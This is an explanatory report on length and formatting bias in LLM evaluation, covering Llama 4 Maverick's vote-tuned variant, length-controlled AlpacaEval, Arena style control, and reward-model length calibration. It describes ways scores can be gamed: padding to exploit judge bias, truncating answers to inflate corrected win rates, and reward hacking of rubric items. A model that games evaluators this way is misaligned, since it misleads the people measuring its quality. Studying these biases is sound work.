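GPT-5.3 Chat was less wordy and less formatted than GPT-4o, while Gemini 3.1 Pro was wordier and more formatted than GPT-4o. These are relative measurements, so they don't show whether the extra text was unnecessary.

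Which of two models writes longer replies can depend on the task. In the simulated mental-health conversations of *VERA-MH* (2026), GPT-5.2's replies were about 41% longer than GPT-4o's, but on coding requests GPT-4o's were longer. *LifeSearch* (2026) measured reports that 12 models wrote for research tasks in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 23,679 characters and Claude Opus 5 averaged 12,264. Such tasks call for long answers, so these figures are not evidence of wordiness.

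### The two versions of Llama 4 Maverick

Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released on April 5, 2025, is the clearest public case of a developer tuning a model for human votes. Meta's announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), advertised a rating of 1417 on LMArena, the operator of Chatbot Arena. The rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", not the model that people could download.

LMArena responded by publishing more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons and changing its policies. It said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* reports that the rules had not specifically forbidden customized models, and that Meta described this one to the press as a chat-optimized version.

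The experimental version ranked second, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). The released version ranked 32nd a week after the launch. The difference in rank may overstate the difference in votes, because many models had nearly equal scores.

Findeis and colleagues gave the released model the same prompts and compared its answers with those LMArena had published from the experimental version. The experimental version was more verbose in at least 97% of pairs, used more bold and italics in at least 96%, and had a more enthusiastic tone in at least 95%. It was also less formal, and The Decoder describes frequent emoticons in its answers.

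Length and formatting probably don't explain the whole difference in rank. When LMArena (now called Arena) adjusted for these features, the experimental version fell only from second to fifth. LMArena later adjusted for emotional tone and emojis too, and the experimental version lost rank again. This customized model may also have given better answers, an advantage that no style adjustment should remove.

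Meta didn't explain in these statements how it customized the model. It could have trained against a reward model trained on votes, chosen among several candidates by their ratings, or written different instructions. The episode shows that a model tuned to win votes can become extremely wordy and effusive, but not that a biased scorer was the cause. It also shows that a company can release a much plainer model than the one it enters in a contest decided by votes.

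### What developers ask for

Developers also choose a style deliberately. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) publicly describes how the company wants its models to behave. According to the commentary *On OpenAI's Model Spec*, the defaults in the first version, from 2024, included "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". Under another default, the model was to use Markdown and a talkative style in interactive chat, but to give software only the requested content, with little formatting.

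A later version had a section on appropriate style, with default guidance on formatting. OpenAI said the goal was clarity and usability, whether the answer was a set of bullet points, a piece of code or a spoken conversation. Under guidance like this, a bulleted answer can be intended rather than a side effect of scoring.

Companies also adjust their assistants' individual habits after release. Willison quotes an OpenAI note on a GPT-4o update that lists "Fewer emojis" among the changes. This shows that OpenAI tried to control emoji use, though it doesn't say in the note whether it changed the training data, the reward or the instructions.

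Users can override much of the default formatting. Freeburg (2026), in *The Last Fingerprint*, asked 12 models for essays of about 1,000 words on ten everyday topics, with and without an instruction to write only in prose. The instruction eliminated headings, lists and bold in 11 models and nearly eliminated them in the other. Some models also have a verbosity setting. But Borisov and colleagues ran their main test without system-prompt instructions on how to behave, so the extra words in that test come mostly from training.

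### Other explanations for the habit

Human votes alone could push a model toward long, structured answers. Findeis and colleagues analyzed about 10,000 pairs from MultiPref, a dataset in which experts, non-experts and GPT-4 Turbo each chose between the same answers. The strength of a preference for a trait is how much more often the preferred answer had that trait than the rejected one did.

| Trait of the preferred answer | Experts | Non-experts | GPT-4 Turbo |
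|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.30–0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| More structured formatting | 0.22–0.23 | 0.25–0.26 | 0.29 |
| More bold and italics | 0.15–0.16 | 0.16–0.17 | 0.21 |

GPT-4 Turbo favored longer answers only slightly more than the non-experts did, so replacing these human labels with GPT-4 Turbo's would strengthen the preference for length only a little. These results are correlations across ordinary answers, so they don't contradict the experiments in which people usually rejected the longer of two similar answers. A reward model could learn to favor length from either kind of labeler, and the finished assistant would look the same.

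Some of the formatting habit predates any quality scoring. Freeburg compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after Meta trained it to follow instructions. Before that training, it already produced 28 Markdown features across ten samples. Much of the technical text on the web uses Markdown, so a model can learn it there. Ten samples from one small model can't show how much of an assistant's formatting comes from web text.

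Freeburg's em dash counts suggest that later training can push the same habit in opposite directions. The original Llama model wrote 0.49 em dashes per 1,000 words and the instruction-trained version wrote none, while GPT-4.1 wrote 10.62. Eight published human essays averaged 3.23, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12. Freeburg attributes the differences between models to reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the comparison doesn't separate its effects from those of SFT.

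Imitation of other models' answers could plausibly cause this style even without biased scoring, since SFT copies style so efficiently. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025) found distinct differences in how often models use bold, headings, numbered lists and bullet points. This is evidence against every developer having copied the same assistant, because their models should then format answers similarly. But developers could have copied different models or changed the style afterward.

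Models may also write more when they are unsure. *Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* examined 14 models on five question-answering datasets and found that wordy answers were associated with higher uncertainty. A model might repeat the question or list several possibilities instead of committing to one. This could explain some long replies to unclear inputs, but it could hardly explain the paragraphs that some models add to a simple command for counting lines in a file. Biased scoring could also encourage models to write more when unsure, if raters give a long evasive answer more credit than a short wrong one.

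### Evidence that would settle it

A developer could separate these causes by giving the same prompts to a model at each stage of training. Answers should become long and formatted after SFT if copied responses are responsible, or during preference optimization if biased scoring is. If the developer had used the biased scores to filter the SFT data, however, the change from biased scoring could also appear after SFT. Testing the reward model on counterfactual pairs would show whether it rewards padding or useful detail.

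The most convincing test would be to retrain an assistant with a corrected scorer and change nothing else. The difference in wordiness and list use between the original and retrained assistants would measure the scorer's contribution.

Outsiders can run parts of this test on open models, but companies generally keep the reward models and preference data behind their commercial assistants private. In its Llama 4 announcement, Meta describes SFT, then reinforcement learning, then DPO, and says Llama judges helped remove more than half of the SFT data as too easy. The announcement gives no measurements of length or formatting between the stages and doesn't mention length in the reward.

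### What extra length costs and buys

Extra length adds little reading time or expense to a single request. Claude Sonnet 4.5's median excess on one-line coding requests was about 440 characters, or roughly 75 words, which would take a little under 20 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. The extra text would cost about $1.65 per thousand requests, assuming four characters per token and an illustrative price of $15 per million output tokens. That expense matters mainly to a company that handles millions of requests.

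The wait is a more noticeable drawback of long answers. *Worth the Wait?* (2026) timed answers in 324,029 conversations in which visitors compared two models. The median answer took 20 seconds to finish, and the median visitor waited 26 seconds for the slower of the two answers. The wait depends not only on length but also on the model's speed and how long it reasons before answering.

Energy use also grows with the number of tokens a model generates. In *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, Poddar, Koley and colleagues found that 12 models often wrote substantially more than necessary across five datasets. In *BenchOverflow*, Feiglin et al. used prompts that provoke extremely long outputs and found that a fixed reminder to be concise made such outputs less common for several kinds of prompt.

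*Demystify Verbosity Compensation Behavior of Large Language Models* found that concise answers were much more accurate than verbose ones, and that the gap did not naturally shrink in more capable models. But hard questions could cause both the extra words and the errors, so shortening the answers wouldn't necessarily make them more accurate.

Extra text and formatting can also help the reader. *MDEval* (2025) treats headings, bold and lists as ways to make a long response more readable. Even a one-fact answer can benefit from another sentence. When Borisov and colleagues asked for the world's largest desert, Gemini 3 Pro named Antarctica and explained that low precipitation, not heat, defines a desert. Their benchmark counts that explanation as excess, but without it a reader who expected the Sahara might think the answer was wrong. The response then listed the three largest deserts, which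 is harder to justify.

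## How does length-controlled scoring work, and how well?

Length-controlled scoring estimates how a comparison would have turned out if both answers had been equally long. It estimates how much length influenced the verdicts and removes that influence from the final score, without changing the answers or the verdicts themselves. It is mainly used to compare whole models. In tests, it removes much of what a model can gain by writing more, but it tends to overrate models that write very little, and it can't distinguish padding from useful content.

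### The regression behind length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval originally did not adjust for length. Its developers had found that, in the data they examined, people had biases similar to the judge's. Once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, models could exploit the judge's bias in ways that probably wouldn't have worked on people. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues therefore asked what a model's win rate would be if its answers were as long as those of the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo.

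For each instruction, the judge gives a probability that the model's answer is better than the baseline's. Dubois and colleagues predict this probability with a logistic regression:

P(m beats b on x) = σ[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ × tanh(d / s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

Here σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)), as in the Bradley-Terry model. The first term, θₘ − θ_b, is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the second term, d is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the standard deviation of such differences, and φ is the strength of the length effect. In the third term, γₓ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and ψ is how strongly each model's results depend on that difficulty.

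The function tanh rises almost in proportion to small differences and then levels off at 1, so the regression assumes that extra length matters less and less. To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the remaining prediction over all instructions:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × average of σ[(θₘ − θ_b) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) × γₓ]

Suppose a hypothetical model has a model term of −0.2, a length coefficient φ of 0.8 and an instruction term of zero. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, tanh(1) is about 0.76, and the predicted win rate is σ(−0.2 + 0.61), or 60%. Without the length term, the win rate is σ(−0.2), or 45%, so the model looks better than the baseline because its answer is longer. Doubling the length difference would raise the uncorrected win rate only to 64%.

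The length-controlled score still behaves like a win rate. The baseline scores 50% against itself, and if two models swap places, the scores before and after the swap add up to 100%. Dividing a win rate by answer length would break both properties.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the instructions once, from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other terms separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the other models' scores. Each model therefore has its own φ, and there is no fixed penalty per word. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) suggests that the length correction explains one model's low AlpacaEval score, because its answers were about 200 characters longer than those of a comparison model. That could be right, but only if the judge favored the model's longer answers.

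Separate fitting also limits the regression to estimating the length effect from variation within one model's answers. If a model always writes far more than the baseline, few of its answers are similar in length to the baseline's, and the estimate for equal lengths is an extrapolation.

### What a model gains by writing more

To see how easily a model could raise its score, Dubois and colleagues asked six models to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the models' win rates in percent.

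| Model | Raw: standard | Raw: concise | Raw: detailed | Controlled: standard | Controlled: concise | Controlled: detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50.0 | 22.9 | 64.3 | 50.0 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 18.3 | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.7 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 15.8 | 9.4 | 23.2 | 30.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 15.7 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 25.3 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 9.2 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 19.3 | 15.8 | 22.0 |
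| Alpaca 7B | 2.6 | 2.0 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate changed by 41 points between the two requests, while its length-controlled rate changed by less than 10. For Mixtral, the correction removed almost all of the effect.

The correction worked less well for the other models. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail still raised its score by 5 points, down from 8.7 before the correction, and that was enough to match the June 2023 version of GPT-4. GPT-3.5 Turbo's range widened slightly, from 5.4 points to 6.2, though it shrank relative to the model's higher score. The remaining gains aren't necessarily errors, because a request for detail can produce a better answer and this test doesn't measure content separately.

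On the leaderboard, the correction raised most of the leading models, because they wrote less than the baseline's average of 2,049 characters. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which averaged 1,140, climbed 20 places as its win rate rose from 15.8% to 30.2%. Open models trained with preference optimization fell the most. One averaged 2,616 characters and fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues consider this consistent with developers having exploited the judge's length bias.

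Across 38 models, controlling for length raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98, where 1 means identical order. The improvement narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Chatbot Arena didn't yet adjust for style, so its rankings included any preference voters had for longer answers. If controlling for length still brought the judge's rankings closer to the voters', the judge was probably more biased toward length than the voters were.

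### The truncation problem

A length correction creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut most of a model's answers to a few characters, keeping only the excellent ones that are about as long as the baseline's. The model would lose nearly every comparison where its answer was short, but the regression would attribute those losses to length and predict that the model would do very well at equal length.

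Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers. The raw win rate was only 3.7%, but the length-controlled rate was 25.9% without any safeguard. They therefore added regularization, a penalty on large values of φ. With the penalty, the regression attributes poor results to the model term first and only the remainder to length. This lowered the score for the manipulated answers to 12.2% and had no noticeable effect on ordinary models.

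A score of 12.2% is still more than three times the raw score, so the safeguard limits the inflation but doesn't eliminate it. Two simpler corrections illustrate the trade-offs. "Gameability" is the standard deviation of a model's win rate across the three kinds of request, divided by its average win rate.

| Method | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Gameability | Points gained by truncation |
|---|---|---|---|
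| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0 |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 |
| Win rate divided by a function of length | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 |
| Average of wins when longer and wins when shorter | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 |

Dividing the score by a function of length resists truncation best, but Dubois and colleagues chose the regression because it did better on the other two tests and its result can be read as a win rate.

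### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena adopted a similar correction in August 2024. LMSYS, which then ran the site, describes it in *Does style matter?* (2024). The correction adds four features to the Bradley-Terry regression that produces the ratings: length in tokens, and the numbers of headers, bold elements and lists.

P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ₁z₁ + γ₂z₂ + γ₃z₃ + γ₄z₄)

Each β is a model's strength, each z is the difference between the two answers in one feature, and each γ is the effect of that feature on votes. Unlike AlpacaEval, the Arena uses the same γ for every model. It also measures differences in proportion to the total:

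z = normalized value of (feature in A − feature in B) / (feature in A + feature in B)

A 20-token gap is then about 0.02 before normalization for answers of 500 and 520 tokens and 0.33 for answers of 20 and 40 tokens, whereas AlpacaEval's formula would treat the two gaps alike.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
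| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If the normalization puts each feature in standard deviations, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally good rival would win about 56% of votes. An answer with one standard deviation more lists would win less than 51%. The coefficient for lists is much larger when the regression leaves out length, because answers with many lists also tend to be long.

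The correction changed the ranking considerably. Tied models share a rank.

| Model | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

The two small models, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, had tied with much larger ones but then dropped well below them. LMSYS also reports that Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially, but it stayed sixth on the overall list. On a subset of difficult prompts, it moved up from fourth to third.

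According to *RSI Arena* (2026), the Arena's leaderboard has shown style-controlled ratings by default since May 2025. *RSI Arena* uses the same four features to rate models from its own collection of votes. It estimates new coefficients from the votes at each stage of its experiment, which is sensible because lists may affect other voters differently than they affected voters in 2024.

Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that in August 2025 its ranking of search assistants went back to the ordinary Bradley-Terry model, without style control, by default, because style affected votes on search assistants differently than votes in ordinary chat. Arena now publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control. In May 2026, it added terms to adjust for two effects other than style. Voters tended to prefer the answer on the left, and models had an advantage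 when a model from the same company had written the earlier turns of the conversation.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) reports an even stronger association with length. An answer 2,000 tokens longer than the one it was compared with won 67% of the time, while an answer 2,000 tokens shorter won 20%. Adjusting for length moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from first place to fourth.

### Comparing answers of similar length

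Regression corrects for length after the judge has compared answers of unequal length. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, proposed removing the difference beforehand. They had GPT-4 Turbo answer AlpacaEval's instructions in five length ranges, from 0–200 to 800–1,000 words. Their benchmark, AdapAlpaca, compares each model's answer with the reference answer from the same range.

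Behind this design is a theory of why judges prefer long answers. Hu and colleagues divide the quality a judge perceives into two parts:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

Desirability covers qualities that don't depend on length, such as correctness, consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. On this account, longer answers win more often mainly because they contain more information.

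The researchers tested the two parts separately. Pasting the same answer three times added length but no information, and the win rate fell below 50%. Answers that were deliberately illogical, biased or full of unrelated detail also lost badly, although their information mass was close to normal. When they asked for more detail without otherwise changing the request, both entropy and win rate rose.

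The experiment with copied text is decent evidence that GPT-4 Turbo didn't reward length as such, though copying is about the most obvious form of padding. The theory's weak point is that it measures information by entropy, which reflects unpredictability rather than usefulness. An answer with many pointless facts can score as highly as one with many relevant ones, so the theory doesn't show that judges were right to reward the extra information.

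Hu and colleagues recruited 25 professionals and researchers from the tech industry to check the benchmark against human judgment. Three models answered under three prompts, which asked for concise answers, detailed answers, and answers that were detailed, relevant and logical ("enhanced" below). The table shows win rates in percent.

| Answers | Ordinary: people | Ordinary: judge | Length-controlled | Matched: people | Matched: judge |
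|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, concise | 10.8 | 16.0 | 35.2 | 29.6 | 28.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, detailed | 61.6 | 65.8 | 54.1 | 56.0 | 55.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, enhanced | 66.7 | 70.2 | 49.4 | 58.9 | 57.8 |
| Llama 3 70B, concise | 5.7 | 11.1 | 25.7 | 7.2 | 6.1 |
| Llama 3 70B, detailed | 46.1 | 50.8 | 38.6 | 42.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, enhanced | 53.5 | 56.5 | 42.6 | 51.6 | 50.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, concise | 9.2 | 13.2 | 31.0 | 8.6 | 7.4 |
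| Qwen1.5 72B, detailed | 45.5 | 42.7 | 38.5 | 40.0 | 38.9 |
| Qwen1.5 72B, enhanced | 46.6 | 48.9 | 40.6 | 43.2 | 44.0 |

On matched answers, the judge's scores were within about a point of people's. Hu and colleagues also note that the length-controlled rate is far from the rate in people's ordinary votes (in one example, 35.2% compared with 10.8%), and conclude that correcting for length afterward is unreliable.

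That comparison is unfair because the regression is meant to predict votes at equal length, not ordinary votes. The column for people's matched votes is a better standard. By that standard, the regression does reasonably well on the detailed and enhanced answers, with an average error of 4.6 points, compared with 7.2 for the judge's raw win rate. On the concise answers it does much worse, with an error of 15.5 points, compared with 7.4 for the raw win rate.

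The length-controlled rate is too high for all three sets of concise answers and too low for all six sets of longer ones, so the regression seems to remove more than the effect of length. When a concise answer loses because it leaves something out, the regression may attribute part of the loss to its length. This looks like a milder, accidental form of the truncation problem.

Loose length matching may explain some of the gap. The reference answers in the shortest range averaged 146 words, and an answer of 40 words would fall in the same range. If the concise answers were much shorter than their references, even the matched votes were between answers of different lengths.

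Another experiment by Hu and colleagues shows where the regression fails. They scored the five sets of reference answers against GPT-4 Turbo's usual answers, which averaged 364 words.

| Average words | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 20.7% | 43.8% |
| 355 | 47.3% | 47.4% |
| 541 | 62.6% | 51.0% |
| 708 | 71.2% | 54.3% |
| 913 | 67.0% | 36.2% |

Up to about 700 words, the correction worked as intended, shrinking a range of 50 points to about 10. For the longest answers, the raw rate fell by 4 points and the controlled rate by 18. Hu and colleagues suggest that very long answers become less desirable, for instance because they are less consistent, which may explain the 4-point drop. The 18-point drop is probably an artifact of extrapolation. Nearly all of these answers were much longer than the baseline's, so there is little basis for the regression's estimate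 of a result at equal length.

Matching requires several reference answers per instruction, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that lengthening or shortening an answer to fit a range can change its quality. Matching also doesn't control for formatting.

### If length carries quality

The main objection to length control is that it removes credit for quality whenever useful content needs space. For example, if one answer gives three good reasons and another gives one, the first is longer because it contains more, and it should win. A regression that uses only the lengths and the verdict will attribute part of that win to length and remove it from the score.

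Dubois and colleagues accept that their method assumes one would want to compare answers as if they were equally long. They defend it by showing that the corrected ranking agrees better with human votes than the uncorrected one. This is a reasonable defense for a chat leaderboard, especially one based, as they say, on relatively simple instructions. It is less reassuring for documents like the legal ones that lawyers compared, whose extra length may well have been useful analysis. A high rank correlation across 38 models of very different ability also can't show whether the correction is fair to two models that are nearly equal.

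The Arena's length coefficient seems to partly reflect quality. In the counterfactual pairs of Bharadwaj and colleagues, people usually rejected the longer version but strongly preferred the structured one. The Arena's coefficients show the opposite pattern, with a large effect for length and almost none for lists. The voters and prompts were different, but the simplest explanation is that Arena voters liked what the longer answers contained.

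Scale AI's regression adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. Users preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may take a long wait as a sign of careful thought, but also that something outside the regression could explain the correlation. If slower models do give better answers, adjusting for loading time unfairly lowers their scores. With that adjustment alone, Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second place to seventh.

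LMSYS acknowledges the problem too, giving the example of a reasoning question, where an answer that explains its steps will be both longer and better. It planned randomized trials to measure the effect of style directly. Arena repeats the warning in its later work on emotional tone, since cheerful answers may also be better. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French site where people compare chatbots, uses the same kind of regression and cautions that a model's corrected score "should not be read as pure skill".

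The correction can also err in favor of long answers. Several leading judges of 2026 give padded answers lower scores. With such a judge, φ could be negative, and setting the length term to zero would raise the score of a model that pads its answers. A user who has to read the padding might prefer to keep the penalty.

Controlling for length alone does not remove style bias. AlpacaEval's standard correction covers only length, although Dubois and colleagues note that the same regression could include other features, such as lists, much as HUB-J's does. In the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a model's length-controlled win rate and its use of bold type rose together.

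### Length control in recent evaluations

Researchers still use length-controlled scores in 2026, but they have less reason to trust AlpacaEval as a ranking of chat models. *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges* (2025) compared several benchmarks with the Arena's style-controlled ranking of 23 newer models. The rank correlation was 0.761 for raw AlpacaEval scores and 0.746 for length-controlled ones, both far below the figures from 2024. Arena-Hard, which also uses a judge, reached 0.905 without style control and 0.882 with it. Length control did help AlpacaEval when its ranking was averaged with one from IFEval, the test of checkable instructions, raising the correlation from 0.891 to 0.925. With only 23 models, differences this small are weak evidence for or against length control, but it no longer shows the clear advantage it had at its release.

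AlpacaEval can also rank versions of a single model differently from similar tests. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) ranked nine versions of Llama 3.1 8B, trained with different DPO settings, on four chat benchmarks. Three of the benchmarks gave closely matching rankings, but each correlated negatively with the fourth, AlpacaEval 2.0, at between −0.17 and −0.42. On two smaller Llama models, AlpacaEval's rankings had agreed with those of the other three. Correlations of that size are weak evidence when they come from only nine versions, and the disagreement may be unrelated to length control.

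*Olmo 3* (2025), a report on an open model, keeps length-controlled AlpacaEval in its tests, with GPT-4.1 as a more reliable judge that also cuts the cost by about 90%. But an appendix discusses whether AlpacaEval is useful, and remarks that developers have an incentive to maximize scores on it "even if we don't like it".

*Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026), which tests ways of limiting length in reinforcement learning, uses length control as one check among several. It reports ordinary Arena-Hard scores, the benchmark's built-in length-controlled scores, direct comparisons and results from a second judge. A conclusion that holds across all of these doesn't depend on one regression being right.

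Length control makes little difference in some tasks. *Reference-Grounded Data Curation for Instruction-Following Thai-English Machine Translation* (2026) uses AlpacaEval's formula and finds that the controlled and raw win rates agree within one or two points. A small correction is expected here because translations of the same text usually have similar lengths.

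## Can training data and reward models be corrected for length and style?

Developers can remove most of the relationship between a reward model's scores and response length, and this has usually improved the models they train on those scores. Knowing how much to remove is harder, because a better answer sometimes needs to be longer. A correction that treats the whole relationship as bias can make a mildly biased scorer less accurate. The evidence is also uneven, since the main corrections were developed and tested on reward models and preference optimization, not on selecting SFT data.

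### Three ways to correct a score

The most direct correction subtracts the part of the score that length predicts:

corrected score = score − average score of responses of similar length

Suppose a 400-token response scores 7 and responses of that length average 6.5, while a 50-token response scores 6 and responses of that length average 5. The short response ranks higher after the correction because it scores 1 point above the average for its length, while the long response scores 0.5 above.

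A developer can also sort the responses into length bands and keep the highest-scoring tenth of each band. This doesn't require estimating how the score changes with length, and the selected data keeps roughly the same mix of lengths as the original pool.

Another approach is to grade criteria such as correctness and relevance separately. This doesn't assume anything about how length relates to quality, but each grade can have its own length bias. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, longer answers satisfied more of the rubric items that require an answer to include something. The paper also points out that longer answers make more claims, each of which could be wrong, so a rubric made up mostly of these items could score an answer higher as it becomes less accurate.

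*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested subtraction on reward models and on the choice of preference pairs for DPO, but not on SFT data. Singhal and colleagues compared rewards within length bands, but only to analyze what reinforcement learning had changed. *SCAR* (Li, Hua and colleagues, 2024) included a limited test of separate criteria on SFT data. It had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade responses for helpfulness and correctness, and selected those with the highest average. Models trained on these responses generally did worse than models trained on data that SCAR's own method selected for style, but the comparison doesn't show whether averaging the two grades reduced length bias.

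Subtraction and length bands have another problem with SFT data, where length depends heavily on the task. Suppose most of the 600-token responses in a dataset are stories, and the scorer gives stories low grades. A simple factual answer padded to 600 tokens would then score well compared with other responses of that length. Grouping the data by task first would make the comparison fairer.

### When correction makes a score worse

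The earlier illustration of a biased filter can show how overcorrection happens. The score is again q + βℓ, where q is quality, ℓ is length and β is the strength of the bias, but quality and length now have a correlation of ρ. The score's correlation with quality is

(1 + βρ) / √(1 + β² + 2βρ)

A regression of the score on length finds a slope of β + ρ. It combines the scorer's bias with the real tendency of better responses to be longer, and it can't tell them apart. Subtracting (β + ρ)ℓ leaves q − ρℓ, which has a correlation with quality of

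√(1 − ρ²)

The table compares the raw score, this full correction, and an ideal correction that subtracts only the bias, βℓ. The last two columns describe the top-scoring 10% of responses, in standard deviations above the average.

| Case | Score | Correlation with quality | Quality of top 10% | Length of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 0.5, ρ = 0.5 | Raw | 0.94 | 1.66 | 1.33 |
| | Full correction | 0.87 | 1.52 | 0 |
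| | Ideal correction | 1.00 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| β = 2, ρ = 0.2 | Raw | 0.58 | 1.02 | 1.60 |
| | Full correction | 0.98 | 1.72 | 0 |
| | Ideal correction | 1.00 | 1.76 | 0.35 |

In the first case, the full correction subtracts twice as much as it should and makes the score worse. In the second, the bias is strong and the real relationship weak, so the same method repairs most of the damage. If ρ is positive and below about 0.7, full correction improves the score only when

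β > ρ / (1 − 2ρ²)

Correcting the bias this way is worthwhile when it exceeds about 0.22 if ρ is 0.2, or 1 if ρ is 0.5. Selecting within narrow length bands has the same effect in this model, since it also removes everything that length predicts.

Comparing responses with padded versions of themselves could help a developer find the right amount to subtract. Padding changes length but not substance, so the average change in score estimates β, the effect of length alone. If the judge scores padded responses lower, the estimate is negative, and a developer might prefer to keep the penalty, as with leaderboard scores.

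### Calibrating a reward model after training

Huang and colleagues assume that a reward is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length. They also assume that, on average, answers of any two lengths are equally good, which in the illustration means that ρ is zero. They estimate the average reward at each length, r̂, by fitting a line to responses of similar length and giving the closest ones the most weight. They then correct one answer's lead over another:

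corrected lead = r(y₁) − r(y₂) − [r̂(length of y₁) − r̂(length of y₂)]

This requires no new labels or training, and calibrating 300,000 responses took 30 seconds on one processor.

The correction was tested on 33 reward models with RewardBench, which measures how often a model picks the better of two responses. The average correlation between reward and length, ignoring its sign, fell from 0.29 to 0.02. The most accurate version, which subtracted a fixed penalty per character before applying the regression, raised accuracy by 3.11 points on average. The regression alone made five models less accurate, by about a point at most. The improvement in most models suggests that, on these test pairs, their length bias was large compared with any real link between length and quality.

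The fixed penalty alone was less reliable, because reward models use different scales. A thousandth of a point per character may be a heavy penalty for one model and trivial for another. When Huang and colleagues asked one model for concise or detailed answers, its win rates still varied by 37.8% of their average with the fixed penalty, compared with 11.8% with the regression.

The calibrated rewards also gave better results in training. Huang and colleagues took five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions and paired the answers with the highest and lowest calibrated rewards for DPO. This raised length-controlled win rates by about 9.5 points for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and 7 for Gemma-2-9B compared with the original rewards. Length-controlled win rates can overrate models that write less, so the results on eight standard benchmarks are a useful check. DPO with one uncorrected reward model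 lowered Gemma's average score on them from 63.7 to 55.3, and calibration made this drop smaller.

The same method works for formatting. Correcting for the number of lists raised average RewardBench accuracy by almost two points.

### Changing how the reward model learns

A developer who can retrain the reward model can try to keep it from learning the bias. *ODIN* (2024) describes a reward model with two outputs, or heads, one for quality and one for length. During training, their sum has to predict which answer people preferred. The loss also includes a term that pushes the length head to follow length and the quality head to ignore it:

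|corr(r_Q, length)| − corr(r_L, length)

Here r_Q and r_L are the rewards from the quality head and the length head. The length head can therefore account for preferences that length predicts, and the quality head for the rest. Another term keeps the two heads from relying on the same internal features. Reinforcement learning then uses only the quality head.

The researchers trained ODIN, a reward model, on 22,065 examples from OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The rank correlation between the model's scores and response length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while its accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. Eight college students compared assistants trained with ODIN to assistants trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, matched for average response length. The students preferred the ODIN assistants at all three lengths tested.

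Accuracy on different kinds of pairs gives a less favorable picture:

| Reward model | Better answer is longer | Better answer is shorter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.8% | 39.3% | 47.5 |
| ODIN | 82.4% | 45.4% | 37.0 |

ODIN still did worse than guessing when people had preferred the shorter answer. This may be because its training measured the correlation between reward and length across answers to many different questions. A reward can be uncorrelated with length across questions and still favor the longer of two answers to the same question. Some of the remaining difference may also reflect real quality, because people preferred the longer answer in 66% of the test pairs.

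Counterfactual data augmentation adds training pairs that contradict the bias. Bharadwaj and colleagues started with preference pairs in which neither answer had a given feature, such as jargon. GPT-4o added the feature to the rejected answer, and the reward model learned to prefer the chosen answer over this new version. On average, this reduced the model's disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%.

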